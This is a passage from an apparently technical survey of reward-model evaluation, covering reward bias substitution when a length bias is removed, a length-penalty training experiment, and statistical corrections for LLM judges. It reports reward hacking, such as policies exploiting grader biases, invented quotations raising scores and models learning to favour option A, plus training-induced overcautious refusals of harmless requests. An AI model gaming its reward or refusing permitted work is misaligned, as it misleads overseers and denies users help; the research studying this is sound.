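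*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, presented by Wen, Lou and colleagues at ICLR 2025, gives some reasons why a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. The study treated one reward model as the true reward and made ten imperfect copies by reversing different shares of its training labels. More accurate copies tended to produce better policies, but the relationship was weak, and copies with similar accuracy could lead to very different overoptimisation. Accuracy predicted the outcome less well when the test prompts differed from those the policy later faced. When policies were trained with PPO, even paraphrasing the test prompts made the prediction noticeably worse. Within a fixed budget, adding answers to each prompt improved the prediction more than adding prompts.

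Tests that go beyond accuracy look more promising, but the evidence is limited. Zang and colleagues selected five reward models with small losses of confidence and five with large ones. They trained two policies against each model, one in ordinary conditions and one with the ten kinds of change mixed in, and GPT-5 compared the two policies. The larger a reward model's loss of confidence, the worse its second policy did against its first (a rank correlation of −0.88). Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. The comparison also shows only how well training withstands such changes, so both policies could be equally inaccurate.

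Lai and colleagues trained the same policy against two graders with nearly equal accuracy on RewardBench 2, RRM-32B (88.5%) and Qwen3-14B (87.9%). The training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed on tests of science, programming and general ability. RRM-32B gave bad reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

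Across a larger group of graders, the policy's final performance correlated at only 0.38 with the grader's accuracy on RewardBench 2, but at 0.92 with the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason. The group seems to have contained seven graders, and much of the contrast comes from the policy that collapsed. Without it, the published figures give correlations of about 0.66 and 0.81. The share of verdicts right for the right reason still predicts performance better, but with six graders the difference could easily be due to chance.

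Best-of-n results don't establish how a reward model will behave in reinforcement learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several ways of training a reward model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. Three of the methods produced reward models that performed about equally well in best-of-n, but the policies trained with PPO against two of those models soon got worse.

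## Why a grader can pass an audit and still fail in training

Lamparth and colleagues prove that when test scores fail to predict how a policy turns out, a better test will not always fix the problem. They studied a routine step in training, in which developers notice that a policy has learned to exploit a bias in the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, then remove that bias from the score and train again. Developers usually check the repair on a fixed set of answers (the audit distribution), but it takes effect on the answers that the newly trained policy writes (the policy-induced distribution), where length, confidence and accuracy may be related differently.

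### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose each answer has a length, a level of confidence and an accuracy (say, the share of its claims that are right), all measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Only accuracy matters, but the reward model adds up all three:

$$r = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{accuracy}$$

The developer removes the length bias by subtracting length, which leaves a corrected score $r'$ of confidence plus accuracy.

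If the features are normally distributed, it is easy to work out what optimisation does. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts it without changing its shape, and the average of each feature $\phi$ moves by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\phi,\, r)}{\beta}$$

Subtracting length from the score therefore reduces each feature's movement by $1/\beta$ times its covariance with length. This changes the movement of only those features that are correlated with length.

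Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy's longer answers are less confident, because hedges take up words, and more accurate, because they include more evidence. Suppose also that length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and +0.5 with accuracy. Optimising the original score raises confidence by 0.5 and accuracy by 1.5, while optimising the corrected score raises both by 1. The correction shortens answers as intended, but it also makes them more confident and less accurate than optimising the original score would.

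Although the corrected score gives confidence no more weight than the original did, confidence rises because the preference for long answers had been holding it down. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

Real features are correlated too. Language models often write more when they are unsure, adding qualifications and explanations. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. Penalising length could therefore encourage flattery. But the researchers found no reliable link with length when they measured flattery by a separate one-word verdict from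 the same models, so the correlation depends on how flattery is measured.

### Four outcomes that look the same in an audit

Suppose an auditor tests both scores on a fixed set of answers in which length, confidence and accuracy are unrelated. The correction raises the correlation between score and accuracy from 0.58 to 0.71 and the share of pairs that the grader ranks correctly from 70% to 75%. Whether this apparent improvement holds in training depends on the reference policy.

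| Longer answers from the reference policy are | Confidence after training, original → corrected score | Accuracy after training, original → corrected score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| Less accurate and less confident | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success with a side effect |
| More accurate and less confident | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Substitution |
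| More accurate | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The audit results are the same in all four cases. The correction also reduces length by exactly 1 standard deviation in each, so a developer who checks only that the trained policy writes shorter answers will conclude that the correction worked in all four.

The theorem generalises this example. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\Phi$ the list of features, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the original score and $\pi'$ the policy optimised against the corrected one. Two quantities describe the outcome:

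$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \qquad\qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

$\Delta J$ is the change in true reward, and $\Delta_j$ is the change in an irrelevant feature that the developer was not trying to correct. For every $\beta > 0$, there are four reference policies for which the joint distribution of $(r, r', R, \Phi)$ on the audit set is identical, but training ends differently:

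- Success: $\Delta J > 0$ and every $\Delta_j = 0$.
- Success with a side effect: $\Delta J > 0$ and some $\Delta_j \neq 0$.
- Substitution: $\Delta J \leq 0$ and some $\Delta_j \neq 0$.
- Overcorrection: $\Delta J < 0$ and every $\Delta_j = 0$.

Anything an auditor computes from that joint distribution will be the same in all four cases, including ranking accuracy, win rates, calibration and correlation with true reward. Because the distribution includes $R$, even an auditor who knows the exact true reward of every test answer cannot tell the outcomes apart. Adding harder answers or more features to the test set does not remove the problem.

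The four cases differ only in the reference policy, and nothing in the audit depends on the reference policy, so the audit results must match. The rest of the proof is to find reference policies that lead to the four outcomes, and the table gives them. This shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur. Lamparth and colleagues have softened their wording accordingly. An earlier abstract stated that the outcomes "produce identical observables", and the revision of November 2026 states that they "can produce" them.

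The definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests, because it includes any increase or decrease in an irrelevant feature. The second feature falls in the published proof but rises in the table above. A policy that became less accurate and less confident would therefore count as substitution, even though it would not be exploiting a new bias.

### When the audit uses the policy's own answers

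The theorem requires the audit answers to come from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and the auditor knows $\beta$, the auditor can forecast the result of training by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in Shapira and colleagues' formula. In the substitution example, the forecast would show accuracy falling from 1.5 to 1.0 after the correction.

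Such a forecast needs a large sample because a few high-scoring answers dominate it. In that example, with $\beta = 1$, 1,000 labelled answers forecast the original score about as precisely as 50 answers from the trained policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, matching the precision of a single answer from the trained policy takes about 160,000 labelled answers, so reweighting is practical only for gentle optimisation.

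Published rankings don't offer even this option, because they test every reward model on the same answers, whatever policy a developer plans to train. The four cases in the theorem correspond to four developers who download the same reward model and use it with different policies. This is common, and earlier experiments with mismatched reward models show that it can produce poor results.

Ranking accuracy also does not measure the spread of the scores, which a correction can change. In the example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the scores on the audit set from 1.73 to 1.41. This has the same effect as keeping the old spread in the corrected score and raising $\beta$ by 22%, so part of any change after the correction may come from weaker optimisation. If length is negatively correlated with the other features on the audit set, removing it can instead widen the spread and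 strengthen optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the standard deviation of the scores before and after each correction.

### What extra measurement is enough

A companion theorem shows that an auditor who also has the true rewards and features of answers from both optimised policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, can correctly identify the outcome from the signs of $\Delta J$ and the values of $\Delta_j$. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined using only those averages. With real samples, the auditor has to treat any change smaller than the margin of error as no change.

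The theorem is mainly useful for deciding what to report. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to use the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, measure true reward on the resulting answers, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A language model used to estimate true reward should not follow the same instructions as the grader the policy was trained against, or it would miss the same errors.

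When true reward falls, developers can also try removing only part of the bias. If a partial correction does better than none, the full correction was too strong. In the overcorrection example, longer answers from the policy are more accurate, so every partial correction to the preference for length reduces accuracy in proportion to its strength.

Outside auditors will find this advice hard to follow. If the developer lets them query the grader, they can run best-of-n with their own policy, but the first theorem shows that a good result with one reference policy doesn't guarantee a good result with another. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies from different model families. That makes a fluke less likely, but auditors still can't test the policy that users will get unless the developer shares it.

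### A length penalty in training

To see whether substitution occurs in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The reward was

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

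with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds, for 600 steps, on prompts from a public dataset of general requests.

They then tested the 12 trained policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, each policy also stated the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the answer key.

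| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two results would have judged it a success. On TriviaQA, however, the policy trained with the stronger penalty was 15 percentage points less accurate and slightly more confident than the one trained without a penalty. Training without a penalty did not noticeably change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused these differences rather than reinforcement learning in general.

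Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the stronger penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The cause of this harm is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which already lowers reward-model scores. But they did not test whether the reward model gave the more confident answers higher scores, or count refusals, which would presumably have been marked wrong. A policy that has learned to be brief might also lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to confidence.

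The penalty was also very strong. With $\lambda = 8$, making an answer 34 tokens shorter raises its score by 2.7 points, or odds of about 15 to 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and this penalty cut them to 22 tokens below their starting length. The milder penalty roughly undid the lengthening. Its effects on accuracy and calibration were in the same direction as the strong penalty's, but at or near the limit of what four runs could distinguish from chance. A developer who only wanted to stop answers from getting longer might therefore have done much less damage.

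Even with the stronger penalty, the size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a simple length penalty can cause this kind of harm but gives little evidence of how often it does.

Sycophancy did not clearly change. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% with the milder penalty and 60% with the stronger one. This is some evidence against the idea that shorter answers are more sycophantic. However, the policy already switched 65% of the time before training, which left limited room for an increase.

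A length penalty may have other side effects in other models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, who applied such a penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The three models' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty.

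### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published methods for removing length bias. Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against length over many answers and subtract it from the scores. Fein and colleagues remove the direction in the network's activations that separates long answers from short ones, as they did for hedging.

The test used the five reward models Fein and colleagues examined. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, once before the correction and once after. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

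On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve cut the correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04, averaged over the five reward models without regard to sign. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In three of the reward models, the preference for longer answers to the same prompt became a preference for shorter ones.

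Suppose that across all prompts, scores rise by 1 point for every extra 100 words, mostly because some prompts call for long answers and also attract high scores. Among answers to the same prompt, scores rise by only 0.3 points per 100 words. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words then turns a 0.3-point preference for longer answers into a 0.7-point preference for shorter ones.

The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the corrected reward model's choices with the uncorrected one's, so 50% means no change.

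| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Curve subtracted | Win rate | Direction removed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

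Removing the direction reduced the correlation in all five reward models and improved the choices of four. AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices got worse, both when the direction was removed and when the curve was subtracted. It was the only model that originally tended to score shorter answers higher, and that tendency may have been useful. On the mathematics problems, subtracting the curve reduced the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%, while most of the other changes there were small.

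An auditor could have caught the change of direction without any training, by calculating correlations separately for each prompt on the same fixed answers. In that respect it is a simpler failure than the ones in the theorem. But those correlations would not have predicted the outcome. Subtracting the curve left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its choices improved, while Skywork-Qwen-8B's got worse.

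Most of the win rates differ by only a point or two, and length-adjusted win rates can still shift when answers change length. Three of the researchers, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had also developed the method that did better. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, policies trained on calibrated scores had length-adjusted win rates 7 to 9.5 points higher than policies trained on uncalibrated scores. The re-tests show that a correction can help one reward model and harm another, but they are weak evidence about which method is better.

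### What thirty papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported all the evidence that the companion theorem requires.

| Evidence about the optimised policy | Papers |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but with too little tracking of side effects | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on true reward | 13 |

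For two of the five papers in the top row, the evidence of harm comes from the re-tests, not the papers themselves. "True reward" here usually means a stand-in, such as a language model's choice of the better answer. Only three of the twelve papers in the middle row tracked any side feature in the optimised policy's answers. All three tracked length, and one also counted refusals. None of the 30 papers measured the confidence of the optimised policy's answers, although confidence is one of the features most likely to change when answers get shorter.

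*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) fits a curve of score against length and builds it into the reward model. In all seven settings it reports, including best-of-n and several training methods, the answers were shorter and had higher length-adjusted win rates. This is reasonable evidence of improvement, but under the survey's demanding standard the paper counts as uncertified because it did not track features such as confidence. The missing measurement does not mean that the correction failed, but a language model used as the judge may itself prefer confident answers, in which case the higher win rates could come partly from an unmeasured increase in confidence.

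Fixed tests can still catch a bad correction, although the theorem rules out relying on them to certify one. The survey found a case where this happened. In 2026, George Wang and colleagues changed how much weight each preference pair had in training a reward model, to try to reduce its biases. The model's accuracy on one set of safety questions fell by 44 points, apparently because it had come to favour short refusals of harmless requests.

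### Biases that nobody has listed

Tracking side effects works only for features that someone thought to measure. A developer who checks length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution among those three, but the policy might have learned to exploit something else. Most methods for editing a reward model have the same limit. As *BiasReducer* points out, they apply a fixed correction to a bias that someone specified in advance.

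Automated searches can make the list longer. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) tests a candidate feature by comparing the scores of answers that differ mainly in whether they have it. In the leading reward model used in the length-penalty experiment, the search found that 10 of 17 candidate features raised the score even though a strong language model judged the answers worse. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official, similar to the quotations that fooled the hypothetical grader earlier. Invented supporting details added about 2.5 points, or odds of 12 to 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

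*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the biases it finds to retrain reward models. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six likely biases in one reward model, and retraining improved three reward models' scores on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench. Both benchmarks are fixed test sets, so these results cannot show how a policy trained against the retrained reward models would behave. A policy does not always learn to exploit its reward model's biases, since during training it may never produce the answers they favor.

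Other shortcuts appear only during training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on mathematics questions in which choosing option A tended to be rewarded. After training, many of the models picked A even on a test that put the right answer in random positions, and their accuracy on that test fell. The models had no such habit before training, and they varied a good deal in how quickly and strongly they acquired it. Testing them beforehand would not have revealed which ones would learn it.

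As the statisticians argue, an auditor doesn't need such a list just to measure the gap. The change in accuracy alone separates the two successes from the two failures in the table of four outcomes, and confidence only helps explain what happened. The labelled answers do have to cover the kinds of questions users ask. MMLU and TriviaQA both have answer keys, but only TriviaQA showed the harm from the length penalty.

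## Estimating the gap with a sample of true labels

When experts have checked a random sample of a policy's answers, the simplest estimate of its accuracy is the experts' pass rate, without using the grader. Two standard corrections combine the experts' verdicts with the grader's verdicts on a much larger set of answers, to try to get a more precise estimate from the same number of expert labels.

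Suppose a grader passes 8,000 of 10,000 answers. Experts check another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the grader scores those as well.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 120 | 44 | 164 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, takes the grader's pass rate on the large set and subtracts its average error on the labelled set. Let $\hat p$ be the pass rate on the $N$ unlabelled answers. For each of the $m$ labelled answers, let $v_j$ be 1 if the grader passes it and $c_j$ be 1 if the experts do, and 0 otherwise. The estimate of accuracy is

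$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v_j - c_j)$$

Averaged over many random samples, the first term equals the grader's true pass rate and the second equals that rate minus accuracy. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives accuracy, whatever kind of mistakes the grader makes. In the example, the average error is (164 − 124)/200, or 20 points, so the estimate of accuracy is 80% minus 20 points, or 60%. The 20 points are also the estimate of the gap, which is calculated only from the 200 labelled answers.

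The variance of the estimate has two parts, one for each set:

$$\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v-c)}{m}$$

The difference $v - c$ is 1 for the 44 false passes, −1 for the 4 false fails and 0 for the other 152 answers, so its variance is 0.20. The two parts are 0.000016 and 0.001, and the 95% margin of error is 6.2 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labelled set, so having the grader score another million answers would barely reduce it.

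### Correcting for two error rates

The other correction dates from 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the grader's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers that it fails. If accuracy is $\theta$, the grader's pass rate is

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

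and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

The example grader has a sensitivity of 120/124 (0.968) and a specificity of 32/76 (0.421), so the estimate is 0.221/0.389, or about 57%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. If $m_0$ of the labelled answers are wrong and $m_1$ are correct, the variance that Lee and colleagues use is

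$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Dividing by $J^2$ multiplies the variance by 6.6 here, and the margin of error comes to about 13 points, twice that of PPI.

### Why one method gives 60% and the other 57%

The experts passed 62% of their sample, which is higher than either estimate. The grader passed 82% of the same sample but only 80% of the large set, so the sample may contain slightly better answers than usual. The methods differ in how far they adjust for those 2 points. All of them fit the formula

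$$\hat\theta = \bar c + \lambda\,(\hat p - \bar v)$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar v$ are the experts' and the grader's pass rates on the labelled sample. PPI sets $\lambda$ to 1, and Fiedler points out that the Rogan–Gladen correction amounts to setting it to $1/J$. A tuned version of PPI, called PPI++, chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the variance smallest.

| Method | $\lambda$ | Estimate | 95% margin (points) | Labels needed for a 3-point margin |
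|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 62% | 6.7 | 1,010 |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 61% | 5.9 | 760 |
| PPI | 1 | 60% | 6.2 | 850 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.57 | 57% | 13.3 | 3,800 |

The last column assumes that the grader can score an unlimited number of answers.

With this grader, the pass rate rises by 0.39 points for every point of accuracy, so the Rogan–Gladen correction multiplies differences in pass rate by 2.57. It treats a 2-point difference in pass rate as a 5-point difference in accuracy. This is right when the two sets really differ, but it makes the estimate worse when the difference is due to chance, and a pass rate measured on 200 answers can easily be off by 5 points through chance alone. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples from the same source, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. They also prove that for pass/fail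 verdicts no well-behaved estimator beats PPI++.

Using the experts' verdicts alone gives a margin of 6.7 points (first row), and adding 10,000 verdicts from the grader reduces that margin by less than a point, even with PPI++.

### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that this is a general problem. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited grader verdicts, the PPI++ estimate has $1-\rho^2$ times the variance of an estimate from the labels alone, so it needs a fraction $\rho^2$ fewer labels for the same precision. They prove that no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and a random sample of labels can save more. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.24, so 200 labels with PPI++ give about the same precision as 260 labels alone.

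Their main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. Using the judge can then reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half, however many answers it scores.

Suppose a policy's answers and a judge's verdicts are each right 95% of the time, so the judge makes as many mistakes as the policy. If all the judge's mistakes are false fails, it catches every wrong answer but also fails an equal number of right ones, and using it saves 47% of the labels. If they are all false passes, the judge passes every answer and saves no labels.

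High agreement is therefore a poor guide to a judge's value. A judge that passed a random 95% of this policy's answers would agree with the true labels 90.5% of the time. Its gap would be zero, but it would save no labels, because an auditor would still need them to find that out. The grader in the worked example agrees with the experts on 76% of answers, well above the policy's accuracy of about 60%, so the theorem's cap doesn't apply to it. Yet it saves only a quarter of the labels.

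Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest share of true labels that a judge could save on real benchmarks. On MMLU, no judge saved more than half the labels except when leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the savings came close to half for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass/fail verdicts consistently increased the savings. With this change, Llama 3.1 405B saved slightly more than half the labels when it graded a model 5 percentage points less accurate than itself, but less than half when it graded a stronger one.

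The cap is higher when judging is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, it can save up to three-quarters of the labels. A grader that runs a program's tests, or has source text the policy didn't have, could do much better than one that only reads the answer. The cap also applies to human graders. When crowdworkers are less accurate than the policy, their verdicts can replace at most half of the expert labels.

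Without the correction, a judge's errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own, and every policy correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. The judge marks those additional correct answers wrong, so the best policy gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues produced this reversal with GPT-4's answers on MMLU, using partly artificial models built to be strictly better than Claude Sonnet. With real models and a different judge, the ranking was scrambled but not fully reversed.

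### What small samples can support

Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, as the labelled sample and estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to its opponent. They used 90% intervals and repeated the random split 1,000 times.

| Method | Average width of the interval (points) |
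|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

An interval 76 points wide is useless for almost any purpose. The judges' uncorrected win rates were also useless, because in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, their intervals never contained the true rate. The human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so even the best correction gained nothing from judges this weak.

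Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% for a policy that is right half the time, and above about 96% for a policy that is right 95% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether this kind of judge is worth using can depend on the task.

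They also recommend choosing how many right and how many wrong answers to label. Their rule would cut the Rogan–Gladen margin in the worked example from about 13 points to about 12. To follow it, an auditor needs answers already known to be right or wrong, and these may be easier or harder for the grader to judge than the policy's own.

As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends using a judge when the squared correlation $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and dropping it when $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. The grader in the worked example, at 0.24, is barely worth keeping. The paper's software needs at least 15 labels to run, but that is far too few for a useful estimate of the gap. In the worked example, 15 labels would give a margin of about 23 points.

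The same paper warns against reporting high agreement between a judge and human raters and then running significance tests on the judge's raw scores, a common practice in published research. In its simulations, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because a more consistent judge has less random noise but can still be biased, so its bias is more likely to produce a significant difference where none exists. In one demonstration, a researcher combines several judges, checks them on held-out data and has two people score a random subset, but still gets a highly significant result that is false.

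When labels are very scarce, accepting a little bias can reduce the total error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate accuracy and the judge's two error rates together, but confine each error rate to a plausible range taken from the labelled sample. In the worked example, specificity would be confined to between about 36% and 49%. The method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than other methods that treat all answers alike. When they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence, mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. An auditor could get the same improvement with about 40% more labels and no added bias.

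*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) finds that auditors with several graders and some labels can waste information by keeping only the most accurate graders. A grader that is wrong 70% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because an auditor can use the labels to spot the pattern and reverse the grader's choices. A weak grader's disagreements can also help identify difficult cases. On RewardBench 2, combining all 174 reward models gave a log loss (a penalty for inaccurate probabilities) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate alone. But Li used half of the benchmark's 1,865 items as labelled data, so the result may not hold for an auditor with 50 labels and 174 graders to calibrate.

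### How a correction goes stale

A developer who has paid for labels will want to reuse them after further training. With reused labels, PPI assumes that the grader's average error has not changed, and the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

Lee and colleagues argue that the second assumption is safer when accuracy changes. Their example judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so it overrates a policy that is right half the time by 10 points. The same judge passes 87% of answers from a policy that is right 95% of the time. Subtracting 10 points from that pass rate gives an estimate of 77%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.87 − 0.3)/0.6, or exactly 95%. An auditor who uses the same judge on the same kind of answers, but with a different share of mistakes, therefore has a good reason to accept the wider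 interval.

Training against the grader is a different situation, because it favours the wrong answers that the grader passes, which lowers specificity. Suppose training reduces the specificity of the grader in the worked example from 0.42 to 0.15, while accuracy stays at 60% and sensitivity does not change. The pass rate becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.968 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.92$$

The gap is now 32 points, but the old PPI correction still subtracts 20 and gives an accuracy of 72%. The old Rogan–Gladen correction gives 88%, a larger error, because it divides the unexpected rise in the pass rate by 0.39. Both methods' intervals would exclude the true accuracy of 60%. Training did not raise accuracy, but the developer would conclude that it had raised it by 12 or 31 points.

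Even light selection can have this effect. Suppose every question is equally hard, and the developer samples four answers to each and shows users one that the grader passes, if any. The grader then passes 99.9% of the answers users see, so its specificity on those answers is close to zero. Accuracy improves from 62% to 73%, but the old PPI correction gives 80% and the old Rogan–Gladen correction gives 108%. An impossible figure like 108% is a useful warning, but software that follows Lee and colleagues would cut the interval off at 100%, which could hide it.

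Fresh labels would expose the change quickly. If specificity fell to 0.15, 100 new labels would include about 40 wrong answers, and the grader would fail about 6 of them instead of the 17 that its old specificity implies. The 100 labels would also give a new estimate directly, with a margin of about 10 points, so an auditor would no longer need the old correction.

Fiedler shows that reused error rates can fail badly even when nobody has trained a policy against the judge. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate on biology, but one of the judges, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (J = 0.09) than for Qwen (J = 0.38).

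| Method (judge: Mistral Large) | Gemma's lead in biology (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates put the estimate further from the truth than making no correction. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead so much that its interval excluded the true value.

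Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a correction. These figures were a clear warning in biology but were less reliable in mathematics. There, the two models differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Checking J also requires labels for every model, which brings back much of the labeling that sharing error rates was meant to avoid.

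### The examples in a judge's prompt

A correction also depends on the judge's exact instructions. Developers often include a few worked examples in a judge's prompt, each with a question, an answer and the right verdict. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the balance of those verdicts matters. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, checked another model's answers about videos against reference answers. They put four examples in its prompt and varied whether one, two or three of them had the verdict "yes".

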